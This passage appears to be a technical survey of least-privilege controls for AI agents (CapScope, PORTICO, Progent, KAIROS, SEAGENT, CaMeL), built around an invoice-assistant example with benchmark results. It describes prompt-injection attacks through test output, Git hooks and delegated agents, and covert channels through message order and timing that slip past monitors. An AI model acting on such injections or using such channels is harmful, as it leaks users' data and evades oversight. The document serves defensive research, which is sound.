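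The limits substantially reduced how many tasks agents solved in tests. Eisenach and colleagues gave agents using Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each of 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems for agents. L3M's agents solved 41.7 per cent of tasks at least once when they had a shell and no reviews, and 27.0 per cent when they had only tools that were reversible or limited by a token. Eisenach and colleagues describe this as about two thirds of what the shell achieves, but the limited agents succeeded in 18 attempts, compared with 34 for agents with the shell, which is closer to half. Claude Code, with its permission checks off, solved 59.5 per cent of tasks, though L3M's developers had not yet tuned their system. Letting the limited agents write their own tools raised the share of tasks they solved from 24.3 to 27.0 per cent, a difference of one task.

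## Adding limits on arguments, delegation and time

Notifier's event grant guarantees that the only outside effect Notifier can request is sending mail. The grant does not limit who receives the mail, what it contains, or how long Notifier keeps the right to send it. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a system can apply least privilege, and a list of event kinds fully covers only the first.

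| Level | Question | What the invoice assistant's grants do |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Which tools does the agent have? | They give Notifier MailSend and nothing else |
| Invocation | Does the current step need this tool? | Nothing. Notifier can send mail on a day when no invoice has come |
| Argument | Which recipient, file or amount? | Nothing. MailSend covers every address |
| Data | How much does the tool return? | Nothing. LedgerRead may return salaries |
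| Delegation | Could a helper get more than its subtask needs? | No module can pass on an entry, but the host needs a rule if modules may start helpers |

The data level depends on what the host's functions return. DuplicateCheck, for example, would return only yes or no. Time matters at every level because a call that is acceptable as the first step of a task may be wrong as the fiftieth.

### Conditions on arguments

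A scoped permission is a pair (k, φ), where k is an event kind and φ is a condition on the event's arguments. The host allows an event e from a module exactly when the module has a scoped permission (k, φ) for which

kind(e) = k and φ(args(e)) is true.

An ordinary grant entry is a scoped permission whose condition is always true. The import check works as before, because it needs only the kinds. But the arguments don't exist until the module runs, so the host has to test the condition on every event.

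Suppose the company limits Notifier's MailSend to the staff address book, which contains anna@firm.example and ben@firm.example. The condition is that every address on the To, Cc and Bcc lines is in the book. Notifier then tries to send three emails:

| Recipients | Result |
|---|---|
| To: anna@firm.example | allow |
| To: pay@fraud.example | refuse, because the address is not in the book |
| To: anna@firm.example, Bcc: pay@fraud.example | refuse, because one of the two addresses is not in the book |

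Without the scope, the host would allow all three emails. If the condition covered only the To line, the fraudster would receive a hidden copy of the third.

The host also has to put arguments into a standard form before it compares them, because a file path such as /invoices/../payroll begins with /invoices but leads to the payroll folder. No module should be able to edit the address book, because an edit could widen Notifier's scope without changing any grant.

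This scope doesn't limit the text of the email, so Notifier could still send Anna the whole ledger. To prevent that, the host could accept only an amount and a date from Notifier and put them into a fixed template.

### A ceiling set before the agent reads anything

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a system that uses scoped permissions to control several coding agents that work together. An orchestrator plans how to repair a faulty program, a runner runs the tests, a patcher edits the code, and a verifier runs the tests again.

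The main example for CapScope is an attack through test output. Someone has tampered with a test so that it prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed, with instructions to put the new key in src/auth/keys.py. The attacker chose this key and could use it to forge login tokens. A list of forbidden files and commands would not stop the edit, because it is an ordinary change to a source file. A single policy for all the agents would also allow it, because the patcher has to edit source files. CapScope stops it because the runner, which reads the notice, has no write permission.

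CapScope's permissions have three kinds: Read, Write and Exec. A Read or Write permission covers a file or folder, and an Exec permission covers commands that begin in a certain way, such as with "pytest", the program that runs the tests. CapScope checks each part of a compound command separately, so an agent can't add a forbidden command after a permitted one. It keeps a separate store of permissions for each agent, outside the text that the models read. Three rules govern the stores:

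1. **Mint.** Before any agent reads a file, a language model receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which permissions the task will need. The host checks the prediction's form and freezes it as the task's ceiling, D.
2. **Derive.** When an agent starts another, it proposes permissions for the new agent. The host may add some that the new agent's role usually needs, which gives a set C′. It then keeps only those that the ceiling covers: C″ = {c′ ∈ C′ : c′ ⪯ c for some c ∈ D}. Here c′ ⪯ c means that the two permissions have the same kind and that c allows every argument that c′ allows.
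3. **Invoke.** The host carries out a call only if a permission in the calling agent's own store covers it.

The orchestrator's own store can be smaller than the ceiling, so the orchestrator can give the patcher permission to write without being able to write anything itself. When any other agent delegates, its own store is the ceiling.

Suppose Notifier could start a helper to send one reminder, and requested three permissions for it: MailSend to Anna, MailSend to anyone, and LedgerRead. Derive would keep only the first. It would drop "MailSend to anyone" instead of narrowing it to the address book, so a helper would get no permissions if the only one requested for it was too broad.

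CapScope has two gaps that other protections must fill. First, the model that sets the ceiling reads file names, which anyone who contributes to the project can choose. Bouras and colleagues did not test attacks through these names. Second, like TACIT, CapScope can't control what a permitted command does once it starts. The tampered test is a program, so without a sandbox it could overwrite the key directly when the runner starts pytest.

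### The 300 runs and the three failures

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They hid the same malicious request in one of five places: a README file, an instruction file called AGENTS.md, a skill file (a set of instructions for a type of task), a comment in the code, or the test output. The request was to run a program in the project or write to one of its files, either of which left a marker on the disk. They tested each combination of project and hiding place three times under each of four forms of control, for a total of 300 runs, all on the model qwen3.5-flash.

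| Control | Attack carried out | Repair completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| A policy for each task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The agents still proposed the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs under CapScope, but the host blocked it in nearly all of those runs. The shared policy is the fairest comparison, because it too was fixed before the agents read anything malicious. So most of the drop from 33 to 3 probably comes from giving each agent its own permissions.

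All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md. If they had fallen among the 75 runs at random, the chance that all three would share a hiding place is about 3 per cent, so this is probably not a coincidence. Bouras and colleagues name two causes but do not say which one applied to which run:

- An agent's permission was wider than its subtask required, for example because it covered a whole folder instead of one file.
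- The malicious text influenced how the orchestrator described a subtask, and so which permissions the new agent received.

The second cause would fit AGENTS.md well, because the agent loads this file automatically and the orchestrator is normally the first to load it. In both cases, the permission was within the ceiling and in the agent's store, so the Invoke rule correctly allowed the call. The invoice assistant avoids the second cause because people set its grants before it reads any invoice, but this also means nobody can tailor the grants to a particular invoice.

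### Withdrawing a right when its purpose ends

Under CapScope, an agent keeps its permissions until its session ends, even those it needs for only a minute. Suppose Notifier has to email an outside auditor during the annual audit, so the company adds the auditor's address to the address book. If nobody removes it afterwards, Notifier can still send the company's figures there a year later. An expiry date helps only partly, because the permission may expire halfway through the audit or last long after it.

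Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, ties the end of a right to an event instead. His system, PORTICO, works from a task contract that someone writes in advance. The contract lists what a coding agent may use from the start, what it may ask for later, and what ends each temporary right. In his main example, the agent is adding a timeout setting to one file and has to change a second file to match:

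1. The agent requests access to the second file.
2. PORTICO finds a rule in the contract that allows this, and issues handles, which are references that each work for one file and one type of effect.
3. The agent reads and edits the file through its handles.
4. The tests pass. PORTICO removes the handles from the agent's list of options and rejects any later attempt to use them.

PORTICO started the tests itself, so it can trust the result. If the agent merely writes that it has finished, nothing changes. Similarly, the audit's closing event should be the accountant marking the audit as finished in the host, not an email saying it is over.

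Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that grants the same rights at the same moments but never withdraws them. In ten runs, the agent tried to reread a file after its right to do so had ended. In six further cases, a language model was told to reuse an old handle to write a file, alter the project's version history or contact another machine. PORTICO blocked every attempt, and the other version allowed them all. These results follow almost directly from the design. They show that withdrawal works in the software, but they do not measure how often agents misuse old rights.

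In a set of tasks that often required rights beyond the initial ones, agents completed 21 per cent when they could not request more. They completed 161 of 185 runs with temporary rights and 180 with a fixed, broader list. On real Python projects, agents succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model with PORTICO, and in all 42 when rights lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended a right too early or had no trusted way to renew it, and some agents didn't ask again.

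A host that withdraws rights also has to check each right immediately before an event takes effect, because the right may end while the event is waiting in a queue. Even with this check, the agent keeps any information it read before the right was withdrawn.

Counting uses is simpler when a right covers a single action. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for long-running agents in which a permission can have an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. The invoice assistant's host could give Bookkeeper one use of LedgerPost for each InvoiceFound event it delivers. A faulty Bookkeeper could still post a wrong amount, but it couldn't post a hundred entries for one invoice.

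### Rules that change during a task

A ceiling fixed in advance doesn't suit every task. Suppose a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in Alice's latest email, and Alice has asked for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account. The user couldn't have known before opening the email that the agent would need Slack. CapScope would have to start with a wide ceiling or stop and ask the user.

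*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the limits change while the agent works. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. A rule might allow Slack messages only to alice, for example. Forbidding rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and may propose a new one after each tool result.

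Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the new policy P′ only narrows the old one, and Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise P′ allows something new and needs approval. Progent checks this with a solver, a program that determines whether a logical statement is true for all possible arguments. In the task with Alice's email:

| What the agent learns | Proposed change | What Progent does |
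|---|---|---|
| Alice wants a summary posted to Slack | allow reading recent mail, looking up the Slack name and posting | asks for approval |
| The user's Slack name is alice | allow posts only to alice | adopts it automatically |
| Another email says to forward the inbox to a stranger | allow sending email, if the model falls for the attack | asks for approval |

The solver finds every expansion but can't determine which ones are legitimate. The first and third requests both come from text in an email. To tell them apart, the approver has to know that the user chose to follow Alice's instructions but not the stranger's.

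On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. Progent approved every policy expansion automatically in this test, so the solver's check blocked nothing and the improvement came from the rules that the language model wrote. With the first policy fixed for the whole task, 2.5 per cent of attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, none did. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of harmless ones.

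*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could lead Progent's model to loosen the rules. The solver now catches any loosening, so such an attack succeeds only if a person or an automatic setting approves the change.

Progent also accepts general rules that people write by hand for all tasks. Shi and colleagues claim that combining a general policy with a task policy never allows more than the general policy alone, but their printed procedure does not support this. If the general policy allows LedgerRead and doesn't mention MailSend, it blocks MailSend when used alone. When the policies are combined, Progent applies the task policy to any call the general rules don't cover, so the task policy may allow MailSend, and only the general policy's explicit prohibitions are binding. A company that wants to use an event grant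 as an upper limit should therefore check the grant separately from the task policy and allow an event only if it passes both checks.

### Showing a tool only when it is needed

Risk-aware gating, which Iyer and Babu (2026) propose in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, works at the invocation level by determining at every step which tools the agent can see. Each tool has a risk level and a description of the facts it requires and produces. A risky tool also requires an authorization fact. For example, the agent can't see the tool for sending email until "recipient confirmed" is true.

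At each step, the system looks for the sequence of tools that reaches the goal with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1, and a high-risk tool adds 4. The system then shows the agent the next tool in the sequence, unless that tool is risky and lacks authorization. In that case, the system shows a tool that can establish the missing fact, such as a confirmation step. If no such tool exists, the system stops and asks for help.

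The operator chooses λ, which sets how heavily the system weighs risk. Suppose one route to the goal takes a single high-risk step and another takes four low-risk steps. With λ = 0.5, the scores are 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and 4, so the system chooses the risky route, which has the lower score. If the tool turns out to have no authorization, the task stalls. With λ = 2, the scores are 9 and 4, so the system chooses the safe route. In Iyer and Babu's tests, half of the tasks that needed authorization failed at the lower setting, and none failed at the higher one.

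The researchers ran 240 attack trials on each of seven language models. The agents made the attacker's call in 25 per cent of trials without the risk rules and in none with them. The 25 per cent figure is a poor guide to real attacks, because it is the share of the researchers' own tasks that contained a risky shortcut. When the attacker could forge the authorization facts, gating did no better than the version without risk rules. The test also sets a low bar for authorization, since reading an email is enough to approve its deletion. A real system should accept an authorization fact only from a person or from a check that the host performs.

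Gating doesn't check arguments. Once the agent can see the tool for sending email, it can send to any address, so the tool still needs a scope.

It is less clear whether hiding tools changes how an agent behaves. Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that showed the agent more options but enforced the same rules. In one set of 20 runs, showing more options increased blocked requests from 67 to 84. In a smaller set, it reduced them from 48 to 39. Neither version carried out a forbidden action, so the protection came from enforcing the rules rather than hiding the options.

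The four systems differ mainly in who sets the limits and how they change:

| | CapScope | PORTICO | Progent | Risk-aware gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | a language model, before it reads any file | whoever writes the task contract | a language model, partly from tool results | whoever writes the tool descriptions |
| When rights can grow | only if the user approves | when the contract allows a request | after approval, which can be automatic | when an authorization fact becomes true |
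| When rights shrink | when one agent starts another | when a trusted event ends them | when the model proposes narrower rules | at every step |
| Limits on arguments | yes | yes | yes | no |

### What the limits cost

Surapani and colleagues recommend judging such systems by their false refusals, delays and demands on users as well as by the attacks they stop. Zhang reports no false refusals out of 119 in tests of Agent libOS, but these were the system's own tests. CapScope's seven failed repairs show what can go wrong:

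- In two runs, the model that set the ceiling left out permission to edit the source code, so the patcher could not make the repair.
- In two others, the runner found the right edit but had no permission to make it, and nobody passed it to the patcher.
- In the remaining three, the tests passed but the session ran out of time.

The first two failures are the policy writer's fault. AuthBench found the same weakness when models wrote policies for terminal tasks. A person who read the ceiling would probably have noticed the omission, but a ceiling that is too wide is harder to notice because the work still gets done.

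On average, runs with CapScope took more than twice as long as runs with no control. Half finished within 208 seconds, but five reached the 900-second limit. Agents often tried again after a refusal. In 27 of the 34 runs in which an agent proposed the attacker's action, it did so repeatedly, and each attempt required another call to the language model. The check itself is probably not the main reason for the delay, though Bouras and colleagues did not measure how much each cause contributed. A host could save time by stopping an agent after several refusals of the same request and notifying a person.

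Asking the user can prevent a false refusal, but people may stop reading the requests. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but the figure suggests that prompts alone are a weak barrier. Progent needs relatively few prompts, because only 6 per cent of its policy updates in the AgentDojo tests were expansions. A prompt should at least show the recipient, the data and the text that led to the request, and let the user approve a narrower version. As a further safeguard, Agent libOS does not let a user's approval replace a missing permission.

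Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose charging agents for extra rights. An agent would start with few rights and borrow others for a limited time, paying from a budget that slowly refills. The price would rise as the agent got closer to a forbidden combination, such as access to untrusted text, sensitive data and an outside channel in the same session. If the agent already had a fraction f of the combination, the system would multiply the price by 1/(1 − f). The multiplier would be 1.5 with one of the three rights and 3 with two, and the system would refuse the third. The price would give an agent a reason to return rights it no longer needs. This is still a proposal, and the three researchers say that agents may not respond to prices reliably.

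The invoice assistant does the same job every day, so a person can write its scopes once, without a language model. They can limit MailSend to the address book and LedgerPost to amounts below 5,000 euros, with the accountant's approval for anything larger. A general-purpose agent has too many tasks for this, and a model may have to write the scopes for each one. In that case, the host should keep a fixed event grant that the model's scopes cannot exceed.

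## What still gets through when tools are mediated

An agent can reach a mediated tool only through a host that checks each call. Harm can get through even if the host makes every check correctly. A tool may do more than its name suggests, several calls that are harmless on their own may together leak information, or a call may contain a false amount. The time at which an email is sent can also carry information.

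### Tools that run other code

Suppose a coding agent maintains the invoice assistant and has RunTests in its grant. A malicious test file, like the tampered one that CapScope couldn't control, could then open a connection or read the accountant's documents. Only a single RunTests event, which the grant allows, would be visible to the host.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with Git. An agent setting up a project reads an attacker's guide that tells it to install a pre-commit hook, a script that Git runs before saving each new version. The agent writes the file and later saves a version, both ordinary steps. The hook then tries to send the user's private key to the attacker.

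The remedy is to isolate the process so that any code the tool runs can reach only what the job requires. KAIROS runs the whole agent in a small virtual machine. The only routes out are the project folder, the network and the user's terminal, and all three pass through a monitor on the host computer. The hook's upload reaches the monitor as a network request, just as if the agent had used a web tool. In the researchers' measurements, the monitor added about 1.9 milliseconds to a file operation and 1.2 to a web request.

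At this level, the monitor receives file paths, addresses and contents instead of event kinds, so a rule about ledger postings is hard to write. A company should therefore keep the event grant as well. Isolation also cannot stop a tool from misusing access it needs. If the tests have to download a library, a hostile test may be able to send the key over the same connection.

### A permitted read followed by a permitted send

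Suppose Anna in accounts wants to know what Ben earns and has secretly added a few lines to Bookkeeper's code. When an invoice from a certain supplier arrives, these lines replace its amount with Ben's monthly salary, which is in the ledger. The assistant has all the scopes proposed so far, including an address book for MailSend and a fixed template for the text.

| Event | Arguments | Checks |
|---|---|---|
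| LedgerRead, from Bookkeeper | Ben's payroll entry | Bookkeeper's grant includes LedgerRead |
| PaymentNoted, from Bookkeeper | 4,310 euros, due 30 June | Bookkeeper may emit it and Notifier may receive it |
| MailSend, from Notifier | to Anna: 4,310 euros, due 30 June | Notifier's grant includes MailSend, Anna is in the address book, and the template accepts an amount and a date |

Anna learns the salary even though every check passes. The host checks that Bookkeeper may read the ledger and that Anna may receive a payment notice, but not where the 4,310 came from. If the address book still contains an outside auditor, the same method can send the figure out of the company.

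*Parallax* (2026) describes the same pattern in an agent that reads a file of login credentials, writes them into a web address and requests the page. A check that examines each action separately cannot detect this if the agent is allowed to read files and request pages. In the invoice assistant, replacing LedgerRead with DuplicateCheck would prevent this kind of leak. If a module needs the confidential figures, the host has to track where they go.

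Tests can also miss such leaks, or mistake authorized work for attacks. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) audited their earlier tests of four small language models with simulated tools. The original scoring could count an ordinary pair of tool calls as a successful attack just because the researchers had altered the tools' descriptions. Of 70 requests it had marked as successful or attempted attacks, 58 were authorized work.

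The audit also confirmed three leaks. In each, a model read an internal note, as its task required, and then wrote the text to an outbox without authorization. In a fourth case, a model sent a weather report to an unauthorized recipient, but this disclosed no protected text. Counting unauthorized calls would not distinguish this case from the leaks, so Ahmed and Abbas judge the whole sequence, including what the agent read, whether it sent the same text, and where.

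Even their corrected scoring would miss the leak of Ben's salary, because it counts a leak only if the agent also made an unauthorized call. To look for such a leak, the company can repeat its earlier trial, replacing the unusual word with an unusual figure in a copy of the ledger.

### Rights that combine across agents

Two Android apps can collude to do what neither could do alone. For example, an app that can read the user's Gmail credentials but cannot use the internet can pass them to an app that has internet access but cannot read the credentials itself. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents have similar problems. In its example, a user installs a stranger's search agent, which contains hidden instructions to ask the smart-lock agent to open the front door before each search. The search agent has no tool for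 the lock, but the smart-lock agent opens the door at its request.

Their defence, SEAGENT, draws a graph while the agents work. The nodes are users, agents, tools and databases, and an arrow shows that information has passed from one to another. Each tool has five labels:

| Label | Possible values |
|---|---|
| What it acts on | local, external, physical |
| What it does | read, write, execute |
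| How serious the effect is | low, moderate, high |
| Whether its results are trustworthy | trusted, unfiltered |
| Whether its results are private | general, personal |

A policy describes a path through the graph and the labels along it. One policy forbids any path from an untrusted agent to a tool whose effect is labeled above low. This includes paths through other agents, so SEAGENT blocks the call to unlock the door even though a trusted agent made it. Another policy forbids any path from a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data to the tool for sending email.

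On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 39.1 per cent of trials without a defence and in none with SEAGENT. With SEAGENT, none succeeded on an extended version of InjecAgent, another set of prompt-injection tests, either. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on other benchmarks, so these results do not show how much legitimate work the same policies would have blocked. On one of those other benchmarks, SEAGENT wrongly stopped two tasks, both because Wikipedia was labelled "unfiltered". The evidence on combined rights is thinner and consists of the front-door case. The researchers' larger test with several agents did not enforce any policies.

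SEAGENT allows any call that no policy matches, so its policies are lists of what is forbidden. It should supplement event grants rather than replace them. Its graph is also coarse. In the invoice assistant, the email policy would stop Anna's trick but also every genuine payment notice, because Bookkeeper always reads the ledger before it emits PaymentNoted.

SEAGENT works while agents run. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a check at the design stage. It starts from much the same idea as the reachability calculation for event grants, and adds a measure of how far apart two rights are. The company arranges its resources in a tree of departments. For actions a and b on two different resources, the distance is

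d(a, b) = F / 2^(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F is a sensitivity factor from 1 to 2. In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, at depth 1. With F = 1.75, the distance between their resources is 1.75/8, or about 0.22. Finance and Legal have only the company in common, so the distance between their resources is 1.75/2, or about 0.88.

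Next, the company draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. It keeps the arrow only if the rights involved are at least a chosen distance θ apart. An agent's effective autonomy is everything it may do itself, plus everything that the agents it can reach along the arrows may do. The design fails if any agent's effective autonomy includes two actions further apart than a second limit, or if someone has not approved an arrow. It also fails if the graph contains one of three patterns:

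- An agent can approve access for another agent that it also influences.
- An agent can influence whoever approves its own access.
- An agent and one that it influences can together reach two areas that the company wants to keep separate.

Suppose the company adds an Approver agent that releases postings above 5,000 euros, and Approver decides from a summary that Bookkeeper writes. Each agent's rights look reasonable on their own, but together they fit the second pattern because Bookkeeper can influence the decision about its own posting. The company could let Approver read the purchase order directly.

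Parisel has not tested the method on real systems. The method ignores time and order, and it assigns a distance of zero between reading a file and deleting it because both involve the same resource. If θ is too high, arrows disappear along with the patterns they would have revealed. The three patterns are probably more useful than the exact distances, since a reviewer can look for the patterns by hand.

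### False content

Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice for 4,800 euros of toner that nobody ordered. The amount is below the limit for LedgerPost, so the host allows the posting. Comparing the invoice with a record that the fraudster can't write to, such as the company's purchase orders, would expose the fraud.

*ConfGuard* (2026) applies this idea to agents that plan machine maintenance. Its monitor checks whether a value fits a physical model of the machine, whereas most other monitors check where the value came from. *ConfGuard* claims that the two checks reject entirely different calls, which is probably too strong, since an absurd reading from an untrusted source would fail both. It still makes sense to use both, because a reading from a trusted but broken sensor can pass the origin check, and a forged but realistic reading can pass the physical check.

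False content can also cause harm through people. If Notifier could write free text, an invoice might cause it to send Anna a message saying that a supplier has a new bank account, and she would send the payment there herself. The fixed template prevents this message, but Anna should still confirm any new bank details by telephone.

### Order, number and timing

A module can reveal a secret without putting it in any event. Lampson called this the confinement problem in 1973. A program that handles someone's data can pass it on through covert channels, which are system features not meant for communication, such as how busy the program keeps the machine.

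In the invoice assistant, Bookkeeper could reveal a salary through the order of its payment notices, even if every notice is genuine. Eight waiting invoices allow 8! = 40,320 orders, enough to encode any whole number of euros below 10,000. If Bookkeeper can read a clock, it could instead choose the minute at which each notice goes out. With 60 minutes to choose from, three notices can encode 60³ = 216,000 values. Bookkeeper could also vary the number of notices.

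The host can close most of this channel by collecting the day's notices and sending them in alphabetical order at a fixed hour, though staff then have to wait until the end of the day for their reminders. Bookkeeper can still leave a notice out, which conveys up to one bit per invoice. The accountant can catch this by comparing the notices with the invoices that arrived.

Approval by a person doesn't remove the timing channel either. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, analyses an agent whose user, Alice, approves the exact text of each reply. An attacker's email tells the agent to send him a private value, and the agent tries to do so after Alice has approved a reply but before it goes out:

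- If the private value differs from the approved reply, the host refuses the attempt, and the reply goes out at its planned time.
- If the two are the same, the host allows the attempt, and the same text goes out one step early.

The attacker receives one identical message in both cases. If he can time it, however, he learns whether the private value matches Alice's reply.

Dongol decides what counts as a leak by comparing the agent with a version that follows the same plan under the same host but never obeys instructions in what it reads. If Alice wants her calendar sent to anyone who requests a meeting, sending it to the attacker is not a leak, because he could have got it with an ordinary request. Sending him a password reset code is a leak, because the comparison version would never do so.

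Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that a host can prevent such leaks by withdrawing every tool that an injected instruction could call. The host must do this by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, and it must never return the tools. The proof assumes that each injected instruction causes a single call, and it covers the content and order of messages but not their timing. An agent under this rule cannot send a reply after reading a stranger's email. The invoice assistant gets a similar benefit while losing less function, because Extractor reads the invoices and never has MailSend, while Notifier sends the mail.

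### Labels that follow the data

Anna's trick works because the salary looks like any other number once it is in PaymentNoted. The main remedy is to label values by their source, as Rajani and colleagues did in their small language. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, does this for agents, and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the total of the March invoices to the auditor, whose new address is in her latest email.

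1. A language model that sees only the user's request writes a short program for the task, in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. To find the address in the email, the program calls a second language model, which has no tools. This model returns only the address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
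5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

An instruction hidden in the email can only change the address that the second model returns. It cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never reads the email. The tags record that the address came from an email, so a policy can block sending anything confidential to that address.

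If the invoice assistant's host tracked values in this way, it could tell the two amounts apart:

| Amount in PaymentNoted | Source | Who may read it | Email to Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 euros | the supplier's invoice | accounts staff | allow |
| 4,310 euros | a payroll entry | payroll staff | refuse |

SEAGENT's email policy would block both notices, because it records only that Bookkeeper has read the ledger. CaMeL can follow each value, but only because its own interpreter runs the program. A host cannot follow values inside a compiled WebAssembly module, so it would have to label everything that Bookkeeper emits after reading the ledger. A compiler could track the data instead, as TACIT does with its classified containers.

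Labels also spread as data mixes, until every value has every label and the labels are no longer useful for making decisions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. Language models make it worse because any word in the input may affect any word in the output. Comparing only the outgoing text with the secret would avoid this problem but miss paraphrases. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) therefore accepts broader labels, and its checker considers every sensitive record that may have contributed to a message.

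A tag shows where a value came from but not whether it is right. Ji and colleagues attacked CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. The attacker had added his own ID to that message, with an instruction to use it. CaMeL's program had the correct steps, but the second model returned the attacker's ID, and he got access. A policy against IDs from messages would have blocked the attacker's ID, but also the daughter's. The owner has to confirm the ID or get it from a source he trusts.

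According to *ConfGuard*, CaMeL solves 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks. When Hempel and colleagues ran it with GPT-4.1, the agent completed only 38.0 per cent of tasks when nobody attacked it, compared with 82.7 per cent without a defence. Nobody was available to approve blocked calls in their tests, which may explain part of the difference. Attacks succeeded in only 0.2 per cent of trials. CaMeL also uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent.

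Writing the whole program in advance is harder when the agent can't predict what it will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The programs averaged 41.1 tool calls, compared with 4.9 for AgentDojo, and had about ten times as many branches. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of their test on open-ended tasks because its program can't change once the task begins.

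A program written in advance can also be checked before anything happens. CaMeL's own policies apply to one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues add a checker that turns the program into a finite set of states and follows every path through them. It can reject a program in which a posting comes before its approval. It can also require that every ticket the agent opens is eventually closed, which a monitor that only stops bad steps cannot enforce. If a program fails, the planning model receives the offending path and tries again. The checker simplifies loops, so it may reject some harmless programs. It also can't guarantee that a planned step will succeed when the program runs.

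### Holding effects back until there is more evidence

At the moment when the agent installs the Git hook, the monitor has little to go on. Many projects have harmless hooks, and the malicious one does nothing until Git runs it. A monitor that must decide immediately will either refuse honest work or let the attack in. KAIROS can wait. Its policy asks three questions about each effect:

1. Does a rule forbid it? If so, KAIROS refuses it.
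2. Do the values that steer it, such as the recipient or the command, come from a trusted source?
3. May the destination receive the data?

If the answers to the last two questions are both yes, the effect goes ahead. Otherwise KAIROS holds it back while the agent continues working. A held file goes into a copy of the folder that only the agent can see, and a held request stays at the network monitor while the agent receives a stand-in reply. Before anything becomes irreversible, a separate language model or a person reviews the whole sequence and releases or refuses the held effects. In the example, the agent saves a version, the hook tries to send the key, and the policy refuses the upload. KAIROS then discards the hook too.

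Some requests need an immediate decision because the agent cannot continue without the result. For example, if the policy cannot approve a request to fetch a page, the separate model has to decide on it before seeing what the agent does next.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, KAIROS reduced the attack success rate from 47.0 to 2.7 per cent. Without attacks, the agent completed 85.1 per cent of tasks, about the same as with no defence. When Hempel and colleagues made KAIROS refuse every effect it would otherwise have held for judgement, the agent completed only 42.7 per cent of tasks, and attacks succeeded about as often as with the full system. The policy therefore provides most of the security, and the later judgement lets the agent complete many tasks that the policy alone would block. KAIROS increased token use by 17.7 per cent in runs without attacks, far less than CaMeL did.

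The benchmarks use simulated tools, so the researchers replaced the virtual machine with an adapter that passed tool calls to the policy. The attack figures therefore reflect the policy and the later judgement but not the isolation. The researchers ran each configuration only once.

KAIROS did less well when the agent had to discover its task while working. On AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks, 1.7 per cent of attacks succeeded, but agents with KAIROS completed 37.1 per cent of the tasks under attack, compared with a published 55.5 per cent for undefended agents. Later steps often depended on something that KAIROS was still holding. In a test where an attacker rewrote each injection up to six times, 8.8 per cent succeeded. These attacks exploited tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document, and the judging model mistook the attacker's text for part of what the user wanted.

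KAIROS has no access to the agent's internals, so it recognises data by comparing text. If 4,310 appears in a payroll file and later in an email, it detects the match. It would miss the same salary written as "four thousand three hundred and ten" or encoded in the order of eight notices. Hempel and colleagues assume that an agent does not deliberately disguise data, and they exclude covert channels. These limits are reasonable for an agent that has followed a bad instruction, but not for a module whose author wants to steal the payroll. It is safest never to give such a module the salaries.
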